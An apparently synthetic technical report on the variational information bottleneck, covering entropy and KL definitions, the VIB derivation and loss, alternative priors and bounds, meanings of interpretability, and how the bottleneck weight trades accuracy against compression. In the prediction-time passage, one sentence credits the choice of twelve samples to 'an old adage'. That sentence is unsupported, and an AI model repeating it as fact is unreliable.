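# The variational information bottleneck and interpretable latent representations: how the bottleneck weight trades accuracy against compression

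## What is an information bottleneck, and what would make a latent representation interpretable?

An information bottleneck is a limit on how much information a model's internal representation of an input can keep about that input. Researchers train models under this limit so that the representation keeps what is relevant to a chosen prediction and discards the rest. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication and compression. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced its present form, and *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) turned it into an objective for training neural networks, called the variational information bottleneck (VIB).

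A shorter description seems easier to understand, so the bottleneck has some appeal as a way to build models that people can inspect. Whether it works depends partly on how one trains the model and partly on what one means by "interpretable", which this literature uses in at least four senses.

### The code inside a digit classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixels. The task is to identify the digit Y in an image X. In Alemi and colleagues' classifier, an encoder network turns the 784 pixel values into a Gaussian distribution over K numbers. The K numbers drawn from that distribution are the latent representation, or code, Z. The decoder receives only the code and assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. The main version used K = 256. Another used K = 2, which let the researchers plot each image as an ellipse that contains its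 code 95% of the time.

Training doesn't specify what each of the K numbers, or coordinates, should represent. One coordinate might vary with the slant of the handwriting. Another might rise with stroke thickness and fall with loop size. The decoder can work well with either, but a person who wants to know why the classifier mistook a 3 for an 8 would much prefer the slant coordinate.

### Measuring information in bits

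Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable A with probabilities p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A code that carries fewer bits than that about the image cannot separate all ten without error.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable when one learns another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the entropy of A that remains once B is known. It is symmetric, and it equals zero exactly when A and B are independent.

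The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from p with a scheme designed for q. It is zero only when the two distributions match. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)) over inputs x. If the inputs are images, it measures how far the distribution of codes for a single image departs, on average, from the distribution of codes over all images.

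Suppose there are only four equally likely images: a thin 3, a thick 3, a thin 8 and a thick 8. The image has 2 bits of entropy, one for the digit and one for the thickness, and the target is the digit alone. Five possible codes compare as follows.

| Content of the code Z | I(X;Z), bits about the image | I(Z;Y), bits about the digit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 2 | 1 |
| The digit | 1 | 1 |
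| The digit, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The thickness | 1 | 0 |
| The same value for every image | 0 | 0 |

The 0.53 comes from the identity. Given a 3, the noisy code is "3" with probability 0.9 and "8" with probability 0.1, while over all images each value has probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits. It is the same for an 8, so the average is also 0.53 bits.

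The right-hand number is no larger than the middle one in any row. This follows from the data processing inequality. The encoder computes the code from the image alone, so the code cannot hold more information about the digit than it holds about the image, or more than the image holds about the digit.

The random draw in the encoder lets training change I(X;Z), the amount of information the code carries about the input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain that in a deterministic network with common activation functions, I(X;Z) is either constant or infinite, whatever the weights. Without noise to blur them, even tiny variations in the code are enough to identify every input.

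### The 1999 problem

Shannon's original theory left aside whether information is relevant to anyone, and Tishby and colleagues wanted to account for relevance. In their leading example, speech, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a recording could be compressed enormously and still keep every word. Rate-distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, does not indicate how to do this because it first requires a distortion function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is. Nobody knows the right function for speech, and an arbitrary one would arbitrarily determine which features count as important.

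Their solution was to let a second variable define relevance. If Y is the transcript, the words are relevant. If Y is the speaker's identity, the voice is. One then looks for the code that keeps a required amount of information about Y while keeping as little as possible about X:

minimise I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ α.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied much the same problem in 1975, for a different purpose. In practice researchers usually replace the fixed requirement α with a price, β, and solve

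maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The bottleneck weight β is the number of bits about the target one would give up to save one bit about the input. With the four images, the code that holds only the digit scores 1 − β, the whole image scores 1 − 2β, and the constant code scores 0. The digit code scores highest for any β between 0 and 1. Above 1, the constant code scores highest, so it is best to keep no information about the image. At exactly 0, the whole image ties with the digit code because excess information carries no penalty.

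Papers differ in where they place β. From here on, this report follows Alemi and colleagues in putting β on the compression term, so a larger β means more compression. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), in which a larger β means less compression, and many authors still use that form. A recent example is *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026), which recovers the angle and velocity of a pendulum from video. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy use both conventions in a single tutorial. A weight of β in one form corresponds to a weight of 1/β in the other.

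The 1999 paper also gives the form of the best code. In the convention adopted here,

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp[−(1/β) KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))].

The closer a code value's prediction about Y is to the input's own, the more often the input receives that value. Two inputs with the same implications for Y therefore get the same code probabilities, however different they look, so the thin 3 and the thick 3 are encoded alike. The KL divergence serves as the missing distortion function, and it follows from the joint statistics of X and Y rather than having to be chosen. The formula can't be solved directly, because p(y|z) on the right-hand side depends on the code one is trying to find. Tishby and colleagues solved it by iteration for small discrete problems. For images, a neural network has to optimise bounds on the two information terms instead, as in VIB.

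### Sufficient and minimal codes

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives two definitions that make "keep what matters and drop the rest" exact. A code Z is sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it loses no information about the target. A sufficient code is minimal if no other sufficient code has a smaller I(X;Z). Among the four-image codes, the whole image and the digit are both sufficient, but only the digit is minimal.

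Some papers, including *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), write minimality as I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) instead. For sufficient codes, the two versions agree when the image determines the digit. When the image leaves the digit uncertain, a code may be unable to satisfy the equality without losing information about the digit. Sufficiency must also be required separately, because the noisy digit code satisfies the equality, with both sides at 0.53 bits, but loses almost half of the available information about the digit.

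Exact sufficiency is a demanding requirement for real data. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the bottleneck as relaxing this requirement in two ways: the code may be random, and it may lose some information about Y if doing so removes enough information about X.

What does minimality buy? Achille and Soatto call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the input but has no bearing on the target, as stroke thickness does here. They prove that for any sufficient code

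I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

For the whole-image code, the right-hand side is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the information about thickness. For the digit code, it is 0. Compressing a code while keeping it sufficient must therefore remove nuisance information, which is irrelevant to the prediction. This is probably the best formal reason to expect compression to help a human reader. The theorem does not specify how the remaining information is arranged across the coordinates, which may matter more to a reader.

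### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This definition does not specify what to measure, and researchers who study latent codes measure several different things.

Many papers measure interpretability by counting active coordinates. If five of 256 numbers differ from zero for a given image, a person has only five to examine. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) presents sparsity as a way to bring out salient features and suppress redundant ones. The count is easy to compute, but its connection to understanding is weaker than it looks. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) calls the relationship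 between sparsity and interpretability unclear and points to known cases in which sparse or prototype-based models acquired units with no obvious meaning.

Others ask that each coordinate encode one factor, a property called disentanglement. Slant should change one number and thickness another. Definitions of disentanglement differ. Achille and Soatto require the coordinates to be statistically independent. Marconato and colleagues require that a coordinate stay the same when one underlying factor is held fixed and the others change. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* requires a separate part of the code for each factor, minimal and sufficient for that factor. A coordinate that encodes only one factor may also not be the only coordinate that encodes it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested units extracted from neural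 networks against concepts such as sentiment, voice and tense. A unit typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. A single unit is therefore usually easy to interpret, but finding everything the model represents about tense requires examining many units.

A coordinate may track a single factor that nobody has a word for, so some researchers also want coordinates to match concepts that people have named. Marconato and colleagues argue that disentanglement alone does not ensure this match, and that the concepts must be those of a particular person. A term like "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Concept bottleneck models aim for this match directly by training designated units to predict labelled concepts. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato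 and Ortega (2025) object that this training makes a unit sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information about its concept, but not minimal, because the unit can contain other information too.

A representation can also be sparse without agreeing well with human concepts. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Klotz matched units to annotated concepts, then changed one attribute of an image and checked whether the matched units responded as they should. Larger dictionaries could make the responses worse, and moderate sizes did best.

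The most demanding meaning of "interpretable" is that the representation measurably helps people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants one slider per coordinate of the representation and asked them to turn one image into another. With images of simple shapes, participants finished 75% of the problems when the sliders matched the true factors (shape, size, rotation and position). They finished 15% when the sliders controlled the code of an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, whose coordinates mix those factors. With curves made of a line plus a sine wave, the corresponding rates were 83% and 34%. Each figure comes from 15 participants, but the gaps are large.

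The results depended heavily on the task. When Ross and colleagues asked people to guess the value of one hidden coordinate from examples, the disentangled code's advantage disappeared, and on the curves people did better with the tangled code (81% correct versus 65%). Participants had found ways to match pictures without understanding the model. The slider task also needs a model that turns codes back into images, which a VIB classifier does not do.

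Evidence of this last kind is scarce. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. Their keyword filter may have missed some, but hardly enough to make such studies common.

### Why bits do not settle the matter

The compression term, β I(X;Z), measures none of these four things directly. A variation on the four images makes this plain. Let the target now be both the digit and the thickness, and consider three noiseless codes:

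- two coordinates, one for the digit and one for the thickness;
- two coordinates, one for the thickness and one that is 1 for a thin 3 or a thick 8 and 0 otherwise;
- four coordinates, one per image, of which exactly one is active at a time.

All three codes carry 2 bits about the image and 2 bits about the target, so the bottleneck objective gives them the same score at every β. Only the digit-and-thickness code has a coordinate with an obvious name for each factor. The four-coordinate code is the sparsest in the sense that most of its coordinates are off. The code with the mixed coordinate is awkward to read, even though its two coordinates are statistically independent and so pass Achille and Soatto's test for disentanglement. Which code would help a person most has to be tested empirically, since it can't be determined by counting bits.

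Achille and Soatto observe that any one-to-one remapping of a code preserves its sufficiency, minimality and invariance to nuisances, and that the bottleneck objective by itself does not constrain disentanglement. They also stress that "minimal" refers to information, not dimension, so a code with 256 coordinates can be more compressed than one with two.

VIB replaces I(X;Z) with an upper bound, the average KL divergence from the encoder's output to a reference distribution that the researcher picks, usually a standard Gaussian. Stretching or bending a coordinate of Z changes this divergence but not the mutual information, so training may favour one layout over another that is equally informative. The favoured layout depends on the reference distribution and the form of the noise, and it need not be the one a person would find easiest to read.

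## How is the objective derived and trained?

Nobody can compute the two information terms exactly for real images. I(X;Z) depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over every image that might occur, and I(Z;Y) depends on p(y|z), which involves the same average. The known exceptions are small discrete problems and jointly Gaussian variables. For other cases, Alemi and colleagues replace each unknown distribution with one that a computer can evaluate. They choose the replacements so that the new objective is never higher than the true one, so a high score on the new objective guarantees at least as high a score on the true one.

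### From the bottleneck to a loss

The derivation starts from an assumption about what the encoder has access to:

p(x,y,z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|x).

Once the image is given, the code does not depend on the label. Statisticians write this as a Markov chain, Y ↔ X ↔ Z. It rules out an encoder that simply copies the label into the code. It also means that the data and the encoder together determine every other distribution, including the best possible prediction from a code:

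p(y|z) = (1/p(z)) ∫ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) dx.

The integral runs over all images, so the first swap replaces p(y|z) with q(y|z), the output of a decoder network. Writing E for an average over images, labels and codes,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)] + E[KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))].

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves a lower bound on I(Z;Y). This bound equals the entropy of the labels minus the cross-entropy, −E[log q(y|z)], the usual loss for training classifiers.

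The dropped term is the gap, which measures how far the decoder is from the best possible one. For the four images of thin and thick 3s and 8s, a code that holds exactly the digit carries 1 bit. If the decoder gives the right digit a probability of 0.8, the cross-entropy is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, so the bound is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. Training the decoder shrinks the gap as far as the decoder's form allows. In Alemi and colleagues' digit classifier, the decoder is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns ten scores into probabilities. Information that this layer cannot use does not lower the loss, so the choice of decoder influences how the encoder arranges the code.

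The second swap replaces p(z) with a prior, r(z), that the researcher picks. The average divergence from the encoder's output to this prior is the rate, R:

R = E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

The rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the gap between them measures the mismatch between the prior and the actual distribution of codes. Suppose the digit code takes the values "3" and "8" equally often, but the prior gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The rate is then 1.74 bits, while I(X;Z) is 1 bit.

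Putting the two bounds together gives

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)] − βR,

with a total gap of E[KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))] + β KL(p(z)‖r(z)). The label entropy H(Y) does not depend on either network, so Alemi and colleagues leave it out. Flipping the sign and averaging over N training examples gives the VIB loss, which training minimises:

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ)‖r(z)) }.

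If the target is the image itself, the same steps give the variational autoencoder loss when β = 1 and the β-VAE loss for other values of β.

Replacing all possible images with N training images is an approximation that affects how one should read a reported rate. Relative to MNIST's 60,000 training images, I(X;Z) cannot exceed log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits, because that many bits suffice to identify each image. Alemi and colleagues found that their digit classifiers did best at rates of roughly 10 to 100 bits. A rate of 100 bits measured on the training set would exceed I(X;Z) by at least 84 bits. The same encoder might carry more than 15.9 bits about the wider population of digit images, but this can't be determined from the training set. It seems safer to treat the rate as a penalty than as a measure of how much information the code contains.

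### What one coordinate costs

The KL term is easy to compute for the usual choice of distributions. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, with independent noise in each, which is known as a diagonal Gaussian. The prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The divergence for one image is then a sum over coordinates, and each coordinate contributes

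½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Some settings for a single coordinate are:

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 2.61 |

In the first row, the coordinate's distribution matches the prior, so its KL penalty is zero. If this happens for every image, the coordinate carries no information about the image, a state known as collapse. The penalty grows when the mean moves away from zero or the noise becomes narrower than the prior.

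Suppose the encoder gives every 3 a mean of 1 and every 8 a mean of −1, with σ = 0.1. The coordinate then carries 1 bit of information, the identity of the digit, but the KL term is 3.33 bits. Widening the noise to σ = 0.5 reduces the KL term to 1.18 bits, although a decoder that uses the sign of the coordinate will now be wrong about 2% of the time. A positive β therefore favours codes that are no more precise than the prediction requires. The last row shows an extreme gap between the KL term and the information carried. If every image has a mean of 0 and σ = 0.1, the coordinate carries no information, but the KL term is still 2.61 bits.

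This matters to anyone who uses a coordinate's KL divergence to judge its importance. In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the 512 coordinates of an image code partly by their average KL divergence and remove those with low scores. The divergence is an upper bound on the information a coordinate carries about the image, so a low value is good evidence that the coordinate carries little, but a high value is weaker evidence that it carries much, since some or all of that value may be the gap between the bound and the actual information. Guo and colleagues also score each coordinate by how sensitive the prediction loss is to it, because a coordinate with a modest divergence can still influence the prediction.

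The formula also shows why the encoder has to be noisy. Once σ is small, halving it again adds almost exactly one bit to the penalty, so the penalty grows without limit as the noise vanishes. The true I(X;Z) would be no better as a training signal, because without noise it is infinite or, on the MNIST training images, fixed at 15.9 bits. Noise limits the information only if the means stay close enough together, and the μ² term penalizes moving them far apart. With β close to 0, Alemi and colleagues saw σ shrink towards zero and the network become nearly deterministic.

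### One training step

For the 256-coordinate digit classifier, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 512 outputs. Half of the outputs are the means. Each remaining output, a, is converted to a standard deviation by ln(1 + exp(a − 5)), which is always positive and starts near 0.007. With means of zero, the 256 coordinates together initially use about 1,660 bits, so training starts with very little compression. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they started the standard deviations near 1 instead.

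Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes μ and σ for each of the 100 images in a batch.
2. The program draws a number ε from a standard Gaussian for each coordinate and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into ten probabilities, and the program takes −ln of the probability given to the correct digit.
4. The program computes the KL cost from μ and σ with the formula above, multiplies it by β, adds it to the prediction loss, and averages over the batch.
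5. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this average, and the optimiser adjusts both networks.

The second step is the reparameterisation trick, which Kingma and Welling introduced for variational autoencoders. If the program drew z directly from the encoder's distribution, backpropagation could not compute the derivatives of z with respect to μ and σ. Moving the randomness into ε makes these derivatives 1 and ε, respectively. One draw of ε per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

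If one coordinate has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the noise draw is ε = −0.6, then z = 0.7. If the decoder then gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8, the prediction loss is 0.223 nats. The KL divergence is 0.82 nats, which adds 0.008 to the loss when β = 0.01. Its derivative is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation, or 1 and −1.5 here, so gradient descent on this term lowers the mean and widens the noise. The prediction loss opposes these changes wherever more precision would help the decoder, and the coordinate settles where the two gradients cancel. If the decoder doesn't use a coordinate, nothing opposes the KL term, and the coordinate drifts to μ = 0 and σ = 1. VIB can therefore end up with far fewer active coordinates than the designer provided.

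At prediction time the code is still random, so two passes over the same image can give different answers. Alemi and colleagues average the decoder's probabilities over several draws:

p(y|x) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ q(y|zₛ), with S = 12.

Predictions in the experiments were averaged over twelve samples of the latent representation, a number that came from an old adage and proved sufficient. Averaging the probabilities can't give a higher log loss than the average log loss of the individual samples, and in these experiments it helped most at intermediate values of β. In tests with deliberately perturbed images, using only the means, with no noise, made no noticeable difference. This is convenient for interpretation because one set of means is easier to inspect than many samples.

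### Fitting the prior to the codes

Most proposed changes to VIB target the mismatch between p(z) and r(z). The best prior is p(z) itself, which would eliminate the mismatch. Because r appears only in the rate, we can give it adjustable parameters and train them on the same loss. For a given encoder, this lowers the loss only by shrinking the mismatch. Alemi and colleagues suggested richer priors as future work. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert, 2019) describes two closely related methods from the same period that already departed from the standard Gaussian. One uses a product of Student's t-distributions and learns their scale and shape. The other multiplies the code by noise instead of adding noise to it, and uses a log-uniform or log-normal prior depending on the network's activation function.

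A tighter bound need not make the code easier to read. When the prior treats the coordinates as independent, as the standard Gaussian does, the rate splits into three parts:

R = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖Πⱼ p(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ)‖r(zⱼ)).

The middle part, called total correlation, is zero only when the coordinates are statistically independent. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that choosing such a prior amounts to adding a penalty on dependence between coordinates. Part of the looseness in VIB therefore pushes the representation towards one definition of disentanglement, and a prior flexible enough to model the dependence would remove that pressure. It is unclear how much harder this would make the representation to interpret, since independent coordinates can still be awkward mixtures, as the four-image example showed.

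Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives each label its own reference distribution. The motivation is that I(X;Z) includes the bits about the label, which one wants to keep. Under the Markov assumption,

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y),

and this difference counts only what the code holds about the image beyond its label. Fischer minimises I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y). With exact information terms this is the original problem again, with γ = 1/β − 1, so γ = 1 corresponds to β = ½ and a larger γ means less compression. The bound is different, however. In place of a single prior, Fischer trains a "backward encoder" b(z|y), which predicts the code from the label, and the loss becomes

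E[log p(z|x) − log b(z|y) − γ log q(y|z)].

The first two terms are the average divergence from an image's code to the reference for its class. In the example where 3s are encoded at 1 and 8s at −1 with σ = 0.1, the backward encoder can learn both positions, and the divergence falls from 3.33 bits to zero.

An advantage of this version is that a residual term of zero means the code holds nothing about the image beyond the label. A rate of 5 bits does not show how much of the code is superfluous unless one knows how many bits the label requires. Fischer notes that common image datasets come close to allowing a zero residual without any loss of label information, because they give each distinct image a single label. The loss also has less influence over the layout of the code than a fixed prior does, because the backward encoder can follow a class wherever the encoder places it. *Why Self-Supervised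 Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) uses the same conditional objective but estimates both terms from the codes in each batch, without learned approximations.

### Estimating the information without a prior

Kolchinsky and colleagues do away with the prior and compare the codes of the training images with one another. Their estimate of the information is

Î = −(1/N) Σᵢ log { (1/N) Σⱼ exp[−KL(p(z|xᵢ)‖p(z|xⱼ))] }.

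The exponential is 1 when two images have the same code distribution and close to 0 when their codes are far apart. Î is therefore log N if all N codes are far apart and 0 if they all coincide. In the example with 3s at 1 and 8s at −1, half of the images share each code distribution and the rest are far away, so the estimate is −log₂(½) = 1 bit, which is correct. The estimate is zero for the constant coordinate that VIB penalizes by 2.61 bits. The formula is still an upper bound on the information about the training images, and it becomes exact when the codes form well-separated clusters with equal noise.

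This method requires more computation than VIB. A batch of n images takes on the order of n² comparisons, versus n for VIB, and codes with many coordinates need large batches for an accurate estimate. The method is also sensitive to the initial noise scale σ. If σ is far too small, all the codes are far apart, the estimate stays at log N, and its gradient is almost zero, so the network can't learn to compress. VIB avoids this problem because its looser compression penalty keeps falling as the noise increases. In both methods, too much initial noise can hide the prediction signal and collapse the code.

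Kolchinsky and colleagues compared the two methods on five-coordinate codes, squaring the compression term in both. At about 3.3 bits of information about the input, their method kept more information about the target on test data in all three datasets: 2.99 bits against 2.88 on handwritten digits, 2.58 against 2.46 on images of clothing, and 1.13 against 1.07 on California house prices. Both methods used one noise level for all inputs, whereas the original VIB lets the noise vary from image to image. The comparison therefore tests the bounds more than it tests VIB as people normally use it.

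The house-price codes also differed in shape. A single direction accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the nonlinear method's code and 69% in the VIB code. Predicting a single number should need only one direction, and a code dominated by one direction is much simpler to plot and inspect. This difference is large while the gains in prediction are modest, which suggests that the choice of bound can matter for readability even when it barely changes accuracy.

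### Tighter and geometric surrogates

Fewer proposals change the prediction side of the bound. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) adds the entropy of the decoder's own predictions, capped at H(Y), in place of the label entropy H(Y) that VIB omits. In the earlier example, the decoder gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 when the code holds the full 1 bit. The bound on I(Z;Y) is then −0.32 bits with H(Y) omitted, 0.40 bits with the decoder's entropy of 0.72 bits in its place, and 0.68 bits with H(Y) restored. The new bound is thus tighter than VIB as people usually write it, but looser than VIB with H(Y) included.

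A constant has no effect on training, so the tightness of the bound is probably not why the method works. The new term varies with the decoder and rewards less confident predictions. Weingarten and colleagues liken it to an existing technique, the confidence penalty. They report higher accuracy than VIB on ImageNet with similar resistance to adversarial attacks, which looks like a benefit of regularising the decoder.

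*Observations Meet Actions* (2025), a paper on control policies, replaces the decoder's bound with InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick the true match for a code from a set of candidates. The resulting objective approximates the information bottleneck but, unlike VIB's, is not a strict lower bound on it.

On the compression side, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *GeoIB*, replace the KL cost with two geometric penalties. One is based on the Fisher–Rao distance between the encoder's output and a reference distribution, a distance that reflects how easily one could tell two distributions apart from samples. Near a standard Gaussian prior, half its square agrees with the KL cost, and both are approximately

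½μ² + ¼(ln σ²)²

per coordinate. The other penalty limits how far the mean of the code moves, relative to the noise, when the input changes slightly. It gives an upper bound on I(X;Z) under a local approximation in which the encoder is linear and the input varies by a limited amount. The first penalty is no such bound. It still measures distance from a chosen reference, so a poor choice of reference remains a problem, and the agreement with KL weakens as the code moves away from it.

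At β = 10⁻⁴, GeoIB was more accurate than VIB on all three of Wang and colleagues' image datasets, but it took roughly twice as long to run. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its accuracy was 85.5%, against 82.7% for VIB. The compression results are less reliable. Wang and colleagues estimated I(X;Z) on MNIST with a neural network method called MINE and obtained 1.69 for GeoIB and 1.81 for VIB. A code that identifies ten about equally common digits with 99% accuracy must carry at least 3.2 bits, or 2.2 nats, so both estimates are too low in either unit, though they may still rank the methods correctly.

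*Geometry as a Missing Axis of Representation Quality* (2025) moves further from the original objective by penalizing the curvature and intrinsic dimension of the code. Under smoothness assumptions, β is the information gained about the target per unit of additional geometric complexity. A smooth, low-dimensional code can still carry many bits, so this penalty does not control I(X;Z), and its β is not comparable with the bottleneck weight in VIB.

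## What happens to accuracy as the weight rises?

Loose bounds, limited capacity and imperfect training complicate the effect of β in neural networks. A pair of Gaussian variables avoids these complications because the best code at every β has an exact formula. Suppose a sensor measures a temperature Y with random error whose variance is a quarter of the temperature's variance. The reading X then has a squared correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8 with Y and carries 1.16 bits of information about Y.

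### An exact Gaussian example

The best code in this case is the reading itself, rescaled and blurred with Gaussian noise. Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, derive its closed form, and the steps are short. Two Gaussian variables with a squared correlation of r² share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. Write ρ² for the squared correlation between X and Y, and a for the squared correlation between X and Z. The code has access to Y only through X, so the squared correlation between Z and Y is the product ρ²a. The two information terms are therefore

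I(X;Z) = −½ log₂(1 − a) and I(Z;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²a).

The objective I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) peaks where its derivative with respect to a is zero:

ρ²/(1 − ρ²a) = β/(1 − a), which gives a = (ρ² − β) / (ρ²(1 − β)).

For the sensor, a = (0.8 − β) / (0.8(1 − β)). At β = 0.2, a = 0.6/0.64 = 0.9375, so the code keeps −½ log₂ 0.0625 = 2 bits about the reading and −½ log₂ 0.25 = 1 bit about the temperature. The results for other values of β follow.

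| β | Squared correlation of code and reading | Bits about the reading | Bits about the temperature | Temperature variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | 1.16 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.12 | 1.12 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 67% |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first bit about the reading adds 0.66 bits about the temperature, the second adds 0.34, the third adds 0.12, and all further bits together add 0.04. Compressing a nearly complete code a good deal therefore loses little information about the temperature. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 removes more than a third of the bits about the reading but only about a tenth of the bits about the temperature.

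Once β reaches a threshold, the best code holds no information. The slope of the information curve at each optimum equals β, meaning that a little more information about X would add β bits about Y per bit. The slope is steepest at the start of the curve, where it equals ρ² = 0.8. If β is 0.8 or more, the penalty for keeping any information about X exceeds the gain in information about Y, so the best code is a constant. The information falls gradually to zero as β approaches 0.8. The code has 57% of the available information about the temperature at β = 0.5, and it still holds 0.04 bits about the reading at β = 0.79. Researchers call such a threshold a phase transition, by analogy with physics.

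Park and colleagues also study heavy-tailed variables, which take extreme values much more often than Gaussian variables do. A code of the same linear form still has a threshold, but below that threshold it is no longer optimal. The diminishing returns and the threshold therefore generalize more readily than the formula.

In the Gaussian calculation, raising β never improves prediction. The formula uses the true joint distribution of X and Y, so there is no overfitting for compression to reduce. Experiments with neural networks have often found that raising β can improve prediction.

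### The 2016 sweeps

Alemi and colleagues trained their digit classifier at many values of β. With 256 coordinates and β = 0.001, it misclassified 1.13% of the MNIST test images. An ordinary network without a bottleneck misclassified 1.38%, which is 25 more of the 10,000 images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered that network's error to 1.34%. Other researchers had already reached 1.17% with the confidence penalty, so the result supports Alemi and colleagues' description of VIB as little more than a decent regulariser.

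The best results came from β between 0.001 and 0.01. Above about 0.01 the error rose sharply. Alemi and colleagues explain that the code then holds less than the 3.3 bits needed to separate ten digits.

This is a surprisingly low β for the digits to start merging. In the earlier example of thin and thick 3s and 8s, the digit was worth keeping at any β below 1, and the same holds for real images if the image fully determines the label. The hundredfold difference must therefore come from the bounds, the network or its training. The two-coordinate version of the classifier, which used a more flexible form of noise, still predicted well at β = 0.1, so a β that is safe for one architecture may be far too high for another.

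The two-coordinate version also shows the weight's effect on a code most clearly. In its plots of 1,000 test images, the ellipses that mark each image's code widen relative to the distances between them as β rises. Images of the same digit overlap first. At β = 0.1 it is hard to tell which 3 a code came from, but usually still easy to tell that it came from a 3. With more compression, different digits begin to overlap, and past a critical value of β the encoding collapses and loses nearly all information about the class. The middle stage appeals to people who want readable codes, because the code keeps the digit but loses the differences between individual images of it. However, two coordinates gave much higher error than 256 at every stage.

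For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues took 1,536 features per image from a network already trained to classify the dataset, then trained new layers with a 1,024-coordinate bottleneck on those features rather than on pixels.

| Model | Accuracy | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretrained network | 80.4% | – |
| New layers, no bottleneck | 78.75% | – |
| New layers, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
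| New layers, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

Most of the 10,000 bits are again slack in the bound, since 20 bits are enough to identify each of a million training images. Even so, the code at β = 0.01 was more accurate and much closer to the 10 bits needed to name one of 1,000 classes. The gain of 1.25 percentage points is stronger evidence than the 25 digits, since the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. But all the versions with new layers were less accurate than the original network. The bottleneck recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding those layers, which is less impressive than improving on a well-trained model.

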